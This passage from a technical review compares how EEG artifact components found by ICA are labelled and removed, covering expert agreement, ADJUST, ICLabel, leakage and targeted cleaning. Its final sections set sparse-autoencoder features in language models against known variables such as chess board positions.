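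Five other researchers who were familiar with ICA found 89% of the blink components in this consensus, 80% of the saccade components and 79% of the muscle components. They found only 68% of the components from single bad channels and 34% of those from rare, large disturbances.

Experts seem to agree more when they only have to separate brain from artifact. In *Automatic classification of ICA components from infant EEG using MARA* (Marriott Haresign, Phillips and colleagues, 2021), three experts disagreed on an average of 15% of components from adults and 18% from infants. When one expert labelled 384 infant components a second time, 17% of the labels changed. This is about as often as different experts disagreed with each other, so much of the disagreement probably comes from ambiguous components rather than different beliefs about what brain activity looks like.

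Experts can agree on a label and still be wrong. In Plöchl and colleagues' eye-tracking study, the two experts marked only a little over half of the eye components when they relied on scalp maps alone.

### ADJUST and the blink selectors

Mognon, Jovicich and colleagues (2011), in *ADJUST*, automated the search for blinks, vertical and horizontal eye movements, and sudden jumps at single electrodes. For blinks, the program measures the kurtosis of the time course and compares the front of the scalp map with the back:

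difference = |average weight at the front| − |average weight at the back|

ADJUST labels a component as a blink only if it exceeds a threshold on both measures and passes two further checks on its map. It sets each threshold from the recording by fitting two bell curves, one for artifacts and one for everything else, and finding where they cross. When a single measure was enough to trigger a detection, overall agreement with experts fell from about 95% to about 80%.

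The test used 630 components from ten people, recorded in a different laboratory from the data used to design the program. Three experts labelled them, and the majority decided. Mognon and colleagues then calculated

agreement = (variance of components with matching labels) / (variance of all components)

and obtained 95.2%. The experts agreed with each other at 95.3%.

Weighting by variance makes this score depend mostly on the eye components. The 43 eye components held 51.5% of the variance, while the 74 components with sudden jumps held 1.7%. A program that missed all 74 but made no other mistake would have scored 98.3%. ADJUST wrongly flagged components with 2.5% of the total variance, which is about 5% of the variance in the components the experts did not mark as artifacts.

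The experts were also told to leave mixed and ambiguous components unmarked, so ADJUST scored better when it kept them. The test did not cover muscle activity, which the team had tried to reduce by filtering out frequencies above 25 Hz.

In *Evaluating the efficacy of fully automated approaches for the selection of eyeblink ICA components*, Pontifex, Miskovic and Laszlo (2017) avoided expert labels in part of their test by adding artificial blinks to 3,072 simulated recordings. They deleted each component in turn and checked which deletion brought the data closest to the clean signal. This identified a blink component in only 55% of the recordings. In the rest, usually because the noise was much larger than the blinks, ICA had not isolated a blink component for an automatic selector to find.

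On the recordings where it had, the team compared ADJUST with two other selectors. EyeCatch compares each scalp map with a library of 3,452 eye maps, and the team's own icablinkmetrics compares each time course with a channel near the eyes. The team also tested the selectors and three human observers on real recordings, which contained 92 blink components and 4,936 others.

| Selector | Blink components found, simulated | Blink components found, real | Other components flagged, real |
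|---|---|---|---|
| icablinkmetrics | 72.6% | 100% | 0 |
| ADJUST | 97.8% | 96.7% | 198 |
| EyeCatch | 91.8% | 100% | 89 |
| Expert | not tested | 96.7% | 6 |
| Competent observer | not tested | 88.0% | 15 |
| Novice | not tested | 88.0% | 48 |

ADJUST correctly left 96% of the non-blink components unflagged, but there were so many of them that only 89 of the 287 components it flagged (31%) were blinks. Some of the other 198 may have been other kinds of artifact, so removing them wouldn't necessarily remove brain signal. The humans had the most trouble with recordings from 128 electrodes, where the expert found 13 of the 14 blink components, the novice found six and the competent observer found five.

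### How ICLabel learned its labels

ICLabel covers all the classes in the table of cues, plus "other". Pion-Tonachini and colleagues collected 203,307 components from 6,352 recordings stored at their research centre in San Diego. More than 250 people used a public website to give over 34,000 labels to more than 8,000 of these components, an average of about four labels per component.

An algorithm combined these labels by estimating how reliable each person was for each class and weighting their votes accordingly. Its starting estimates were that designated experts choose the right class more than 99% of the time and unknown contributors about 42% of the time. It adjusted these estimates as labels accumulated. The team counted only labels from people who had submitted at least ten, which left 5,937 usable components.

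The classifier is a neural network that takes a component's scalp map as a small image, its spectrum from 1 to 100 Hz, and its autocorrelation, which measures how closely a signal resembles a delayed copy of itself. It returns seven probabilities that add up to 1. During training, errors on brain components counted double.

For the final test, six experts labelled 130 components from ten other recordings. The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates for the separate classes:

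balanced accuracy = (1/C) × Σ (correctly labelled components in class i / all components in class i)

where C is the number of classes.

| Classes | Balanced accuracy | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (brain, everything else) | 84.1% | 50% |
| 5 (brain, muscle, eye, heart, other) | 61.3% | 20% |
| 7 (all) | 59.7% | 14% |

ICLabel was especially good at recognizing eye components, clearly beating IC_MARC, its closest competitor. One version of IC_MARC did better on muscle. ICLabel often confused channel noise with "other". The experts had identified only one heart component, so the test provides almost no evidence about that class, even though this component determined a seventh of the seven-class score.

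The test may have been easier than ordinary use. An early version of ICLabel helped choose the components by picking those it assigned to each class with the highest probability, so clear examples were probably overrepresented.

Most of ICLabel's errors were components it labeled "other" when the experts had chosen a specific class. The "other" class contains unidentifiable noise and components in which ICA failed to separate several signals. With 64 or more channels, most components typically belong to this class, so how an analyst handles them can matter more than the classifier's accuracy on the remaining classes. *SPEED* keeps these components, which risks leaving artifacts in the data, while an analyst who keeps only "brain" components risks removing brain activity.

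### Why agreement is not truth

A classifier trained on expert labels also learns the experts' mistakes. If experts label 100 components as brain activity and 20 of these are really merged artifacts, a classifier that copies the experts scores 100% against their labels, while a better one that rejects only the 20 artifacts scores 80%.

ICLabel's labels were especially likely to reflect shared beliefs, because the website taught contributors the cues in a tutorial and let them practise by comparing their answers with other people's. Many of the walking studies required both a "brain" label and a low residual variance, but these are partly the same test, since the cues for a brain component included a smooth, dipolar map.

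Comparing classifiers doesn't solve the problem that expert labels may be wrong. ElSayed, Westerkamp and colleagues (2025), in *AutocleanEEG ICVision*, gave pictures of 3,168 components to a general-purpose AI model and compared its labels with those of ICLabel and human experts. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.677 between the AI model and the experts and 0.661 between ICLabel and the experts. On 18.9% of components, the two programs agreed with each other but not with the experts. The comparison counts all of these as errors by the programs, although the experts may have been wrong about some. The figures also need caution because the paper reports that the AI model and the experts agreed exactly on 59% of components but that all three sets of labels agreed on 67.6%, which is impossible if both figures describe the same components.

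Consistent labels are not necessarily accurate. Delorme, Truong and Pion-Tonachini (2024), in *Automatic EEG Independent Component Classification Using ICLabel in Python*, found that two versions of ICLabel differed by less than 0.001 percentage points, which shows only that the new version reproduces the old one. Tou and colleagues had no second rater for their muscle study, so they trained simple models to predict their rater's decisions from 17 measured features. Good predictions would show that the rater followed stable rules, but the rules could still be wrong. The same concern applies to automatic descriptions of dictionary features when the only test is whether another judge agrees.

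### One label for a mixed component

A single label can't describe a component that mixes a blink with frontal brain activity. ICLabel's probabilities help somewhat, but they don't measure how much of each signal a component contains. Contributors to the website could choose several classes because they saw a mixture or because they couldn't decide. A result of 60% brain and 40% muscle could therefore mean a real mixture or a pure component that is hard to recognize.

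The final label can also depend on how the analyst groups the classes. Suppose a component receives 45% for brain, 40% for muscle and 15% for eye. Brain is the most probable single class, but the two artifact classes total 55%. In the ICLabel test, grouping the classes changed the label of five of the 130 components.

In *Content-specific coordination of listeners' to speakers' EEG during communication*, three raters placed each component on a seven-point scale from purely neural to purely artifactual. Such a scale lets raters record their doubt, but the analyst still has to choose a cut-off for deleting components.

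### ICLabel outside its training conditions

In the clearest recent failure, ICLabel did not label any of 92 heartbeat components from young children's EEG as heart. Arledge, Hollen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Wrong?*, found these components in the resting EEG of 27 of 47 children aged three to seven. ICLabel gave 66 of the components a 0% probability of being heart and the others less than 5%, and it labelled 13 as mainly brain.

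These errors could have changed the result of a clinical trial. Among the children with heartbeat components, leaving them in the data raised average theta power from 0.51 to 0.71 and beta power from 0.53 to 0.71. It also made a family therapy appear to affect beta power, an effect that disappeared when the team removed the components. The children had worn ECG electrodes, but the team identified the heartbeat components by eye, requiring at least two of four visual signs. Regular heartbeat spikes are hard to mistake, so the evidence of failure is convincing, although a comparison with the ECG would have made the exact count more reliable.

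ICLabel's training data contained no infants. *Minimum data requirements and automated preprocessing for reliable EEG biomarkers in Rett syndrome* warns that the classifier may label children's brain components as "other", and uses it only to find eye and muscle components. Marriott Haresign and colleagues tested another classifier, MARA, which separates brain components from artifacts. The version trained on adult data disagreed with an expert on 38% of infant components. Retraining it on 617 infant components reduced this to about 25%, still above the 18% on which experts disagreed with each other.

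Most of the evidence on small electrode caps also comes from MARA. Marriott Haresign and colleagues cite an earlier study of adults in which MARA's error rate was 9% with 104 channels, about 13% with 32 and 32% with 16. ICLabel probably has similar trouble, because scalp maps contain less detail when there are fewer electrodes. The decomposition may also be worse. *A Systematic Review of Techniques for Artifact Detection and Artifact Category Identification* reports that ICA works best with 32 or more electrodes and performs worse with fewer than eight.

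Movement is another problem because ICLabel, which Ledwidge and colleagues used on their runners, had no mobile EEG in its training data. Both that study and *Optimizing EEG ICA decomposition with data cleaning in stationary and mobile experiments* judged cleaning by the number of components that ICLabel classified as brain. That number would also rise if cleaning made an artifact look more like brain activity. *EEG-cleanse*, a pipeline for recordings of full-body movement, applies ICLabel to up to three versions of the same signal and combines the results by a vote. This can reduce random errors, but it cannot correct a mistake that ICLabel makes on every version.

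*Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends using ICLabel to support expert inspection rather than replace it, especially with unusual data. An expert would probably have caught the children's heartbeats, but might well accept a movement artifact that looks like cortical activity. Snyder and colleagues' swim-cap recordings could serve as a negative control for "brain" labels from experts and classifiers, and the recordings from paralysed volunteers could serve as one for "muscle" labels.

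## How sources split and merge, and what subtraction then does

A label such as "eye" or "brain" can mislead if ICA has merged several sources in one component or split one source across several. The main causes are too few channels, sources that are active together, scalp maps that change, too little data, and channels that duplicate each other. (Sparse autoencoders have a related problem called feature splitting.)

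Deleting an eye component that also contains brain activity can shrink the brain signal at some electrodes and reverse its sign at others. It can also exaggerate the difference between two experimental conditions. Researchers can easily mistake this exaggerated difference for an improvement, because they often judge a cleaning method by how clearly it brings out an expected effect.

### More sources than channels

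ICA returns at most one component per channel. *Applying dimension reduction to EEG data by Principal Component Analysis* describes recordings as typically having more sources than channels (Artoni, Delorme and Makeig, 2018).

To see what happens to a surplus source, add a muscle to the two-electrode example and let it reach both electrodes with a weight of 0.6. A component that contains only the blink needs two weights, w₁ for the frontal electrode and w₂ for the occipital one, that meet three conditions:

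- keep the blink: w₁ + 0.1w₂ = 1
- cancel the alpha wave: 0.2w₁ + w₂ = 0
- cancel the muscle: 0.6w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0

No pair of weights meets all three conditions. The pair that keeps the blink and cancels the alpha wave is (1.02, −0.20), and it lets through 0.49 of the muscle's strength. The pair that keeps the alpha wave and cancels the blink lets through 0.55. A muscle signal of 10 µV adds 4.9 µV to the blink component and 5.5 µV to the alpha component, so ICA has split the muscle and merged it with both other sources. Deleting the blink component removes 4.9 of the muscle's 6 µV at the front but only 0.5 of its 6 µV at the back.

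### Sources that are active together

Extra channels don't help when the sources are dependent. FastICA and many other algorithms force their components to be uncorrelated, so if two real sources are correlated, at least one component has to contain some of both. This is why matching areas in the two halves of the brain can share a component, and so can an artifact and a brain response that follow the same stimulus.

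Transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS) is an extreme case. A magnetic pulse from a coil on the head activates the cortex, but it also activates scalp muscles and causes other artifacts, which look much the same after every pulse. Atti, Belardinelli and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the accuracy of ICA-based artifact removal from TMS-evoked potentials*, tested whether ICA can separate such artifacts from the brain's response. They gave one volunteer 1,000 pulses over the motor cortex. As a clean response, they used the EEG from 100 to 300 ms after each pulse, when the sharp artifacts were over. They added a simulated artifact to it, ran FastICA, deleted the component that best matched the artifact, and computed

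error = ‖clean − cleaned‖ / ‖clean‖

where the bars stand for the square root of the summed squares over all channels and time points. Perfect cleaning gives 0%, and deleting the whole recording gives 100%.

When the artifact was identical in every trial, the error was above 60%. In one example with an error of about 60%, the cleaned response fell almost to zero around the artifact's peak. The error dropped below 20% when about 60% of the artifact had a random phase, or when the timing of its peak varied over at least 40 ms, roughly the artifact's duration. Using 1,000 trials instead of 50 made no difference when the artifact was too regular, since more data can reduce random errors in the unmixing matrix but can't make dependent sources independent.

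The evidence comes from one volunteer and a simple simulated wave. Atti and colleagues also chose an artifact whose scalp map differed clearly from those of the brain signals, so some real artifacts may be harder to remove.

The team also proposed a warning sign that doesn't require a clean recording. One version is

V = 1 − (mean square of the trial average) / (mean square of the single trials)

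V is 0 if a component has the same time course in every trial and close to 1 if nothing repeats. In the simulations, cleaning was more accurate when the removed components had a higher V. Blinks should therefore be fairly safe to remove if they occur at random moments, but riskier if they regularly follow a stimulus.

### Reducing the data before ICA

Many analysts shrink the data with PCA before running ICA, keeping only the principal components with the most variance. Artoni and colleagues note that most commercial EEG software recommends this, because ICA then runs faster and leaves fewer components to inspect. As few as 10 to 15 principal components can hold 95% of the variance in a recording with 64 or more channels.

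To measure the harm, they reanalysed 14 memory-task recordings, 13 of which Delorme and colleagues had used to compare algorithms and one of which that comparison had left out. Keeping 95% of the variance reduced the average number of components with a residual variance below 15% from 30 to 10 per person. It also made the components less stable. The team measured stability by resampling each person's trials 50 times and rerunning ICA, and the median score fell from 90% to 76%.

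The drop from 30 to 10 is weaker evidence than it looks, since PCA leaves fewer components of any kind. The typical component fitted a dipole better after a strong reduction, with a median residual variance of about 20% without PCA and below 10% when the team kept 85% of the variance. A search for one brain rhythm is more informative. Without PCA, a component with theta activity over the middle of the frontal scalp appeared in 11 of the 14 people. It appeared in only six when the team used PCA to discard 1% of the variance, and in five when it discarded 5%.

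PCA causes this loss because it keeps the directions in the data with the largest variance, and that variance often comes from eye movements and other strong sources. A weak brain source usually lies partly in the discarded directions. The rest of it remains in the data, but there may be too few components left for the source to have its own.

### Scalp maps that change

One component can't describe a source whose scalp map changes during the recording. Atti and colleagues give the example of mains hum that needs several components because it reaches the electrodes in several patterns. The spike potential of the eye muscles presents a similar problem.

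If the electrode cap slips halfway through a recording and the blink's weight at the back of the head rises from 0.1 to 0.3, ICA may return one blink component for each half. An analyst who recognizes only one of them will leave half of the blinks in the data. Splitting one source can also force others to merge. With only two electrodes, there would be no components left after the two for blinks, so the alpha wave would have to share one of them.

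One remedy is to run ICA separately on short segments in which the maps hardly change. *Suppression of overlearning in independent component analysis* (Sebek, Bortel and Sovka, 2018) reports that for muscle artifacts, such segments often last less than a few seconds. Segments this short give ICA very little data.

### Too little data for the number of channels

Sebek and colleagues show the consequences with two recordings, each two seconds long and containing an obvious muscle artifact. With nine electrodes at the front of the head, ICA separated the muscle activity from the EEG. With 111 electrodes across the head, ICA spread muscle and brain activity over all the components. Each component was flat apart from occasional bumps and looked like neither muscle activity nor EEG.

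ICA has to find 81 entries of the unmixing matrix with nine channels, and 12,321 with 111 channels, from the same two seconds of data. If there are as many channels as time points, a weighted sum of the channels can produce any time course, including one that is zero except for a single bump. A lone bump is very far from Gaussian, so it can score better than a real source on ICA's criterion, a problem researchers call overlearning. Removing drifts below 1 Hz didn't prevent it in this example because the bumps lasted only about 50 ms.

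Reducing the data with PCA suppresses overlearning but has the drawback that Artoni and colleagues measured. They suggest using fewer channels instead for very short recordings. Sebek and colleagues run ICA on each electrode together with its nearest neighbours, then combine the cleaned results. They report that this works better than other ICA-based methods for short recordings with many channels.

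They also point out that a clean-looking recording can hide a loss of information. After they deleted four of the nine components in their nine-channel example, the recording still had nine channels but only five independent signals.

### Ghost components

Some recordings have fewer independent signals than channels even before ICA starts. The number of independent signals is called the rank. Two routine steps can reduce it:

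- Average referencing subtracts the mean of all channels from each one, so the channels add up to zero. With three channels, A + B + C = 0, and A can be calculated from the other two.
- Interpolation replaces a faulty channel with an estimate from its neighbours, which adds no new information.

If ICA still has to return one component per channel, it produces an extra one. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ICA's bug*, call this a ghost component and examined one in a demonstration recording from a visual attention task. It showed no visible response to the stimuli, and its spectrum was flat, like that of random noise, which would have been enough to identify it. But its scalp map looked normal and overlapped with that of the strongest component. A single dipole fitted the two maps about equally well (residual variances of 3.5% and 3.6%), so a dipole test would have accepted the ghost component.

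In *This is no "ICA bug"*, Delorme and Makeig (2023) argue that the algorithm works as intended and that the error lies in giving it data with too low a rank. A separate function in EEGLAB is supposed to catch this, but rounding makes a quantity that should be exactly zero come out slightly above zero. In 39 average-referenced recordings with 64 channels, one method of calculating the rank at double precision wrongly gave 64, while a second method correctly gave 63 every time. EEGLAB used the larger of the two estimates until 2023, when it switched to the smaller one, as Kim and colleagues had proposed. The two groups agree on the remedy, and their dispute over the word "bug" doesn't affect the finding that a ghost can pass a dipole test.

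### How subtraction can invert a brain signal

The effect of deleting a merged component depends on how much of each source it contains. In the two-electrode example, the blink has a strength of 100 µV and the alpha wave 10 µV, and the correct result after cleaning is 2 µV at the front and 10 µV at the back. Now suppose that the blink component also contains half of the alpha wave. Its value is 100 + 5 = 105 µV, and its scalp map is still (1, 0.1). Subtracting it leaves:

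- frontal: 102 − 105 = −3 µV
- occipital: 20 − 10.5 = 9.5 µV

The alpha wave is only 5% smaller at the back of the head, but at the front it is upside down and larger than before.

This happens because the subtraction spreads the leaked alpha activity according to the blink's scalp map. The blink map is strongest at the front, where the real alpha wave is weakest. If the component contains a fraction k of an alpha wave of strength a, the cleaned signals are (0.2 − k)a at the front and (1 − 0.1k)a at the back:

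| Fraction of alpha wave in blink component | Frontal result | Occipital result |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 4 µV | 10.2 µV |
| 0 (correct) | 2 µV | 10 µV |
| 0.1 | 1 µV | 9.9 µV |
| 0.2 | 0 µV | 9.8 µV |
| 0.5 | −3 µV | 9.5 µV |

A negative fraction means that the component contains the alpha wave upside down, so that deleting it adds alpha activity to the front.

Differences between conditions change in the same way. If the alpha wave is 10 µV in one condition and 20 µV in another, the true frontal difference is 2 µV. With k = 0.5, the cleaned values are −3 and −6 µV, so the difference is −3 µV, which has the wrong sign and is 1.5 times as large as the true difference. With k = −0.2, the cleaned values are 4 and 8 µV, so the difference doubles to 4 µV.

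Leakage can also carry noise to sensors that didn't have it. In *Unusual failure mode of ICA in particular subject*, a forum thread about the MNE analysis software, participants concluded that an eye component also contained high-frequency noise, and that deleting the component had added this noise to other sensors.

The amount of leakage can vary for a given recording because the same algorithm doesn't always reach the same solution on the same data, as Klug and Gramann (2020) note in *Identifying key factors for improving ICA-based decomposition of EEG data*. Pontifex (2017) found that this uncertainty changed the size of the P3, a positive brain wave that begins about 300 ms after a stimulus, after the blink components were removed. The change depended on the algorithm and the electrode.

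### Measuring leakage between blinks

A leak of 5 µV into a component is hard to notice during a blink, when the component reads 105 µV instead of 100. Between blinks, the component should read zero, so the leaked 5 µV is all that remains. *EEG is better when cleaning effectively targets artifacts* (Bailey, Hill and colleagues, 2024) used this idea to test the usual procedure.

Their main recordings came from 63 people doing a go/no-go task, which requires responding to some stimuli and holding back on others. The team ran ICA, identified the eye components with ICLabel and deleted them. They then averaged only trials that were at least 400 ms from any blink and in which the eye components never exceeded 50 µV at the forehead. Deleting the eye components should have changed almost nothing in these trials.

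At the middle of the forehead, however, the difference between go and no-go trials in the P3 period grew from about 1 µV to about 2 µV, and the effect size (Cohen's d) rose from 0.63 to 1.05. Across all electrodes, the condition explained 39% of the variance, up from 33%.

Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the no-go response, which is positive over the front and middle of the head and negative at the forehead, on the other side of the dipole. The eye components had picked up some of the negative part, probably because its source lies close to the front of the head. The go response has its maximum further back and was hardly affected. Suppose, for illustration, that the true forehead voltages are −3 µV on go trials and −2 µV on no-go trials, and that the eye component contains −1 µV of the no-go response. Deleting the component leaves −3 and −1 µV, which halves the no-go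 signal and doubles the difference between conditions.

Leakage can also reduce an effect. The team repeated the test with 27 people who judged whether pairs of words were related. An unrelated word evokes a larger N400, a negative brain wave about 400 ms after the word. The eye components contained part of the true difference between related and unrelated words, so deleting them reduced the effect at the forehead.

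Two further analyses of the go/no-go data showed that the errors spread beyond the forehead electrodes. A single dipole fitted to the P3 moved slightly but significantly towards the back of the head, as expected after removing signal from the front. Estimated connectivity between the forehead and the back of the head increased. The measure ignores signals that reach both places without delay, so volume conduction alone doesn't explain the increase. The team suggests that deleting local activity at the forehead made signals from further back more prominent there, but calls this speculative.

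The uncleaned trials may not be a perfect standard, because the team had no eye tracker. An average eye movement of 0.1 degrees could produce a signal of 1 to 1.6 µV. If people moved their eyes slightly differently on go and no-go trials, part of the change could be eye signal that was correctly removed. Leakage is still the more likely explanation for much of the change, because Dimigen's still-eye test excluded such movements more strictly and also showed distortion, especially after poor ICA training.

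### Cleaning only the artifact

Bailey and colleagues' alternative leaves the eye components in place between blinks. Their targeted method works as follows:

1. Find the eye components with ICLabel and icablinkmetrics.
2. Mark the 400 ms on either side of each blink, and any other stretch in which the component stays unusually large for at least 100 ms.
3. Estimate the artifact's waveform within the component, using a wavelet transform that picks out the dominant frequencies.
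4. Subtract this estimate only in the marked periods, fading it in and out over 200 ms to avoid sudden jumps.

The method recognizes muscle components by the slope of their spectrum and removes only their frequencies above 15 Hz. It doesn't change other kinds of artifact component.

The table compares four methods on the go/no-go trials without eye artifacts. The error is the typical difference between the cleaned and uncleaned average responses at the forehead, except in the last column, which covers all electrodes. CCA-GED and denoising source separation are other ways of dividing a recording into components.

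| Method | Error, go trials | Error, no-go trials | Variance explained by condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye components left in | – | – | 32.1% |
| Targeted cleaning | 0.40 µV | 0.35 µV | 34.0% |
| Deleting whole ICA components | 1.59 µV | 1.32 µV | 41.2% |
| CCA-GED | 1.50 µV | 1.28 µV | 34.5% |
| Denoising source separation | 1.89 µV | 1.71 µV | 24.0% |

Targeted cleaning distorted the response least and gave nearly the original effect size. CCA-GED came almost as close to the original effect size, but it distorted the forehead response about as much as deleting whole components did. An accurate effect size therefore doesn't prove that the underlying signal is intact.

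The test strongly favours the targeted method because it makes few changes between blinks by design. During a blink, it may still remove brain activity along with the artifact, so if people blink more in one condition than in another, that condition could lose more brain signal. The 15 Hz limit for muscle components is unsuitable for studies of gamma activity. The method also didn't fully solve the connectivity problem, since estimates remained higher than in the uncleaned trials. Bailey and colleagues suggest that for connectivity studies with few blinks, discarding the affected periods may be better than correcting them.

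### Whether deleting components improves results

*EEG is better left alone* (Delorme, 2023) found that automatically rejecting eye and muscle components did not reliably improve how well the data revealed differences between experimental conditions.

Zhang, Garrett and colleagues (2024), from Steven Luck's laboratory, responded with a different test. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of artifact correction and rejection in event-related potential research*, they argue that earlier studies largely ignored the possibility that blinks differ between conditions and so create a false effect. They examined five well-known brain responses in a public collection of recordings from 40 students and found that blinks differed systematically between conditions for several of them.

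In the word-pair task, people blinked more often after related words. To measure the blinks, the team subtracted the voltage below the eye from the voltage above it. Before correction, this signal differed significantly between conditions during the N400 period. ICA removed most of the difference but left 2.79 µV.

Some of the remainder could have been the N400 itself, spreading to the electrodes around the eyes. Across participants, however, the size of the remainder correlated with the blink difference before correction, even after controlling for the N400 effect (r = 0.40), but not with the N400 effect after controlling for the original blink signal (r = −0.03). At least part of the remainder was therefore uncorrected blink activity.

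This remainder probably matters little near the top of the head, where researchers usually measure the N400. A blink that measures 200 µV at the forehead typically measures about 30 µV at the top of the head. If the remainder spreads the same way, it adds at most about 0.4 µV there. But at the forehead, researchers could easily mistake it for a brain response.

Blinks added to the N400 effect near the top of the head, so it looked larger before ICA than after. Deleting the blink components made the result smaller and more accurate, but this would look like a loss in a comparison based on effect size. If blinks also differed between conditions in Delorme's data, component rejection may have done more good there than the results suggest.

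### Why a larger effect is not proof of better separation

Cohen's d for two conditions measured in the same people is usually

d = average difference / standard deviation of the differences

Better cleaning should mainly reduce the standard deviation, because it removes random noise. In trials without artifacts, it should not change the average difference. In Bailey and colleagues' forehead data, however, the average difference roughly doubled, while the effect size d rose by a factor of only 1.7. The standard deviation must therefore have increased by about a fifth, although this is a rough estimate from rounded averages. The larger d came entirely from the larger average difference.

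Zhang and colleagues measured noise separately from the effect. For an average voltage, their standardized measurement error is the standard deviation across a person's trials divided by the square root of the number of trials. If 100 trials have a standard deviation of 10 µV, the error is 10/10 = 1 µV. If discarding the 19 worst trials reduces the standard deviation of the remaining 81 to 8 µV, the error falls to 8/9 = 0.89 µV, so discarding them is worthwhile. In their recordings, discarding trials with extreme voltages did reduce the error overall. But this measure can't detect overcorrection, because a method that deleted all brain activity along with the noise would reduce the error to zero.

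Bailey and colleagues used the same public N400 recordings as Zhang and colleagues but processed them differently. Zhang and colleagues found leftover blink activity, which enlarges the N400 effect at the forehead. Bailey and colleagues found that deleting eye components had removed part of the brain's response, which reduces the effect there. If both errors occurred in one analysis and were equally large, they would cancel out, and the effect size would be correct despite them.

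## Language-model features checked against known variables

A language model's internal signals mix many concepts, much as EEG recordings mix eye, muscle, heart and brain sources. A method called a sparse autoencoder separates these signals into features, which people interpret as "French text" or "a knight on f3". These interpretations are easier to test than those of EEG components, because researchers can choose what the model reads, record every internal signal exactly, and change any signal to see what the model does.

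Some features follow known variables closely, but methods that learn from labelled examples usually detect the same variables better. The best sparse autoencoders make clear errors even on artificial data built to suit them. Two common tests that remove features have also proved unreliable.

### From electrodes to activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents each token by a list of numbers called an activation, which is analogous to the voltages at all the electrodes at one instant. Many researchers assume that each concept has its own direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the concepts present, each multiplied by the concept's strength. This is the mixing model of ICA, with a direction in place of a scalp map.

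A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that takes an activation apart and rebuilds it. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard form for an activation x:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

W_E does the job of ICA's unmixing matrix. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so h lists how strongly each feature is active, and most of its entries are zero. The columns of W_D are the features' directions, which together form the dictionary, and b_E and b_D are constants. Training minimizes the loss

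L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

where ‖x − x̂‖² is the error of the rebuilt activation and λ‖h‖₁ is the sparsity penalty, a constant times the sum of all the strengths. Some newer SAEs have no penalty and simply keep the strongest few features.

ICA returns at most one component per channel, but an SAE usually has many more features than the activation has dimensions, so no W_E can cancel every unwanted feature, for the same reason that two electrodes can't separate three sources. SAEs handle this by assuming that only a few features are active at once, whereas ICA assumes the sources are independent.

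In an invented example, each activation has two numbers and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An activation of (3, 4) could consist of the first direction at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, or of the third alone at strength 5. Both rebuild it perfectly, but the strengths add up to 7 with two features and 5 with one, so the penalty is lower for the single feature. That feature is correct if the third concept is present, but if the text contains the first two concepts together, the SAE has merged them.

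### Board positions as the known variable

An eye tracker records when the eyes move, independently of the EEG. Board games offer a similar independent record, because anyone who knows the moves can work out where every piece stands. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two existing small language models, one for chess and one for Othello, that predict the next move in a written record of a game. The records list only moves, yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and earlier studies had recovered the board position from both models' activations.

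The team defined 768 yes-or-no variables for chess, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and 128 for Othello. They then treated every feature as a detector and scored it by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the positions in which the feature is active and the piece is there, FP those in which it is active without the piece, and FN those in which it misses the piece. Suppose a knight stands on f3 in 100 positions. A feature that is active in 80 of these and in 20 others scores 160/200 = 0.8. One that is active in all 100 but also in 900 others scores only 200/1,100 = 0.18, although it never misses the knight. A feature therefore has to stay quiet when the variable is absent.

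Coverage is the F1 of the best feature for each variable, averaged over all variables. The second measure is board reconstruction, for which the team selected features that were right at least 95% of the time when active and used them together to predict the positions in 1,000 new games.

| Measure | Best SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.52 | 0.99 |
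| Board reconstruction, chess | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Board reconstruction, Othello | 0.95 | 0.99 |

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. Its near-perfect scores show that the model represents the position, so the lower coverage is due to the SAE. EEG researchers rarely have such a baseline, so when no component matches a known source, they often can't tell whether ICA failed or the source's signal never reached the electrodes.

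The gap between coverage and reconstruction is probably due to features that detect common arrangements of pieces. When such a feature is active, each piece in its arrangement is almost always in place, but the feature is inactive when the same pieces appear in other arrangements. Many of these features together can describe the board even though few match a single piece on a single square. If an analyst labelled one of them "knight on f3" after looking at its strongest examples, the label would fit those examples, but the feature would actually be detecting the whole arrangement.

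Dictionaries of 4,096 and 8,192 features scored equally well on the usual measures, which were sparsity and how well the rebuilt activations preserved the model's predictions, but the larger ones matched the known variables of the board better. These results depend on which variables the researchers chose, however, and the model may still use a feature that matches none of them.

### A dictionary built from labels

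In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a dictionary whose features they knew in advance and used it as a standard for judging sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had traced how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, solves this task. The three attributes that matter are the name that is the answer, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first.

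To get the feature for "the answer is Mary", the team averaged the activations over all sentences with that answer and subtracted the average over all sentences. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three features, one per attribute. To change Mary to Anna, they subtracted Mary's feature and added Anna's. For the correct result, they replaced the whole activation with one from a sentence that contained Anna and recorded the model's output. On edits that changed the output often enough to be informative, the labelled dictionary agreed with this result more than 80% of the time.

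The SAEs did less well. Makelov and colleagues could use SAEs trained on sentences from the task to edit the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer, but they had to change more features. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more changes for a measurable effect, and did about as well as task SAEs with directions left random. The team had not tuned its SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might narrow the gap.

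They also found out why some known attributes had no features. In one part of the network, the answer name and the repeated name affected the output about equally, but SAEs found features for many of the answer names and few of the repeated ones. The answer names had slightly longer vectors, and when the team shrank these vectors in the activations, the SAEs found more of the repeated names. A missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a concept. ICA training has a similar bias towards strong signals.

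### Labelled concepts in ordinary text

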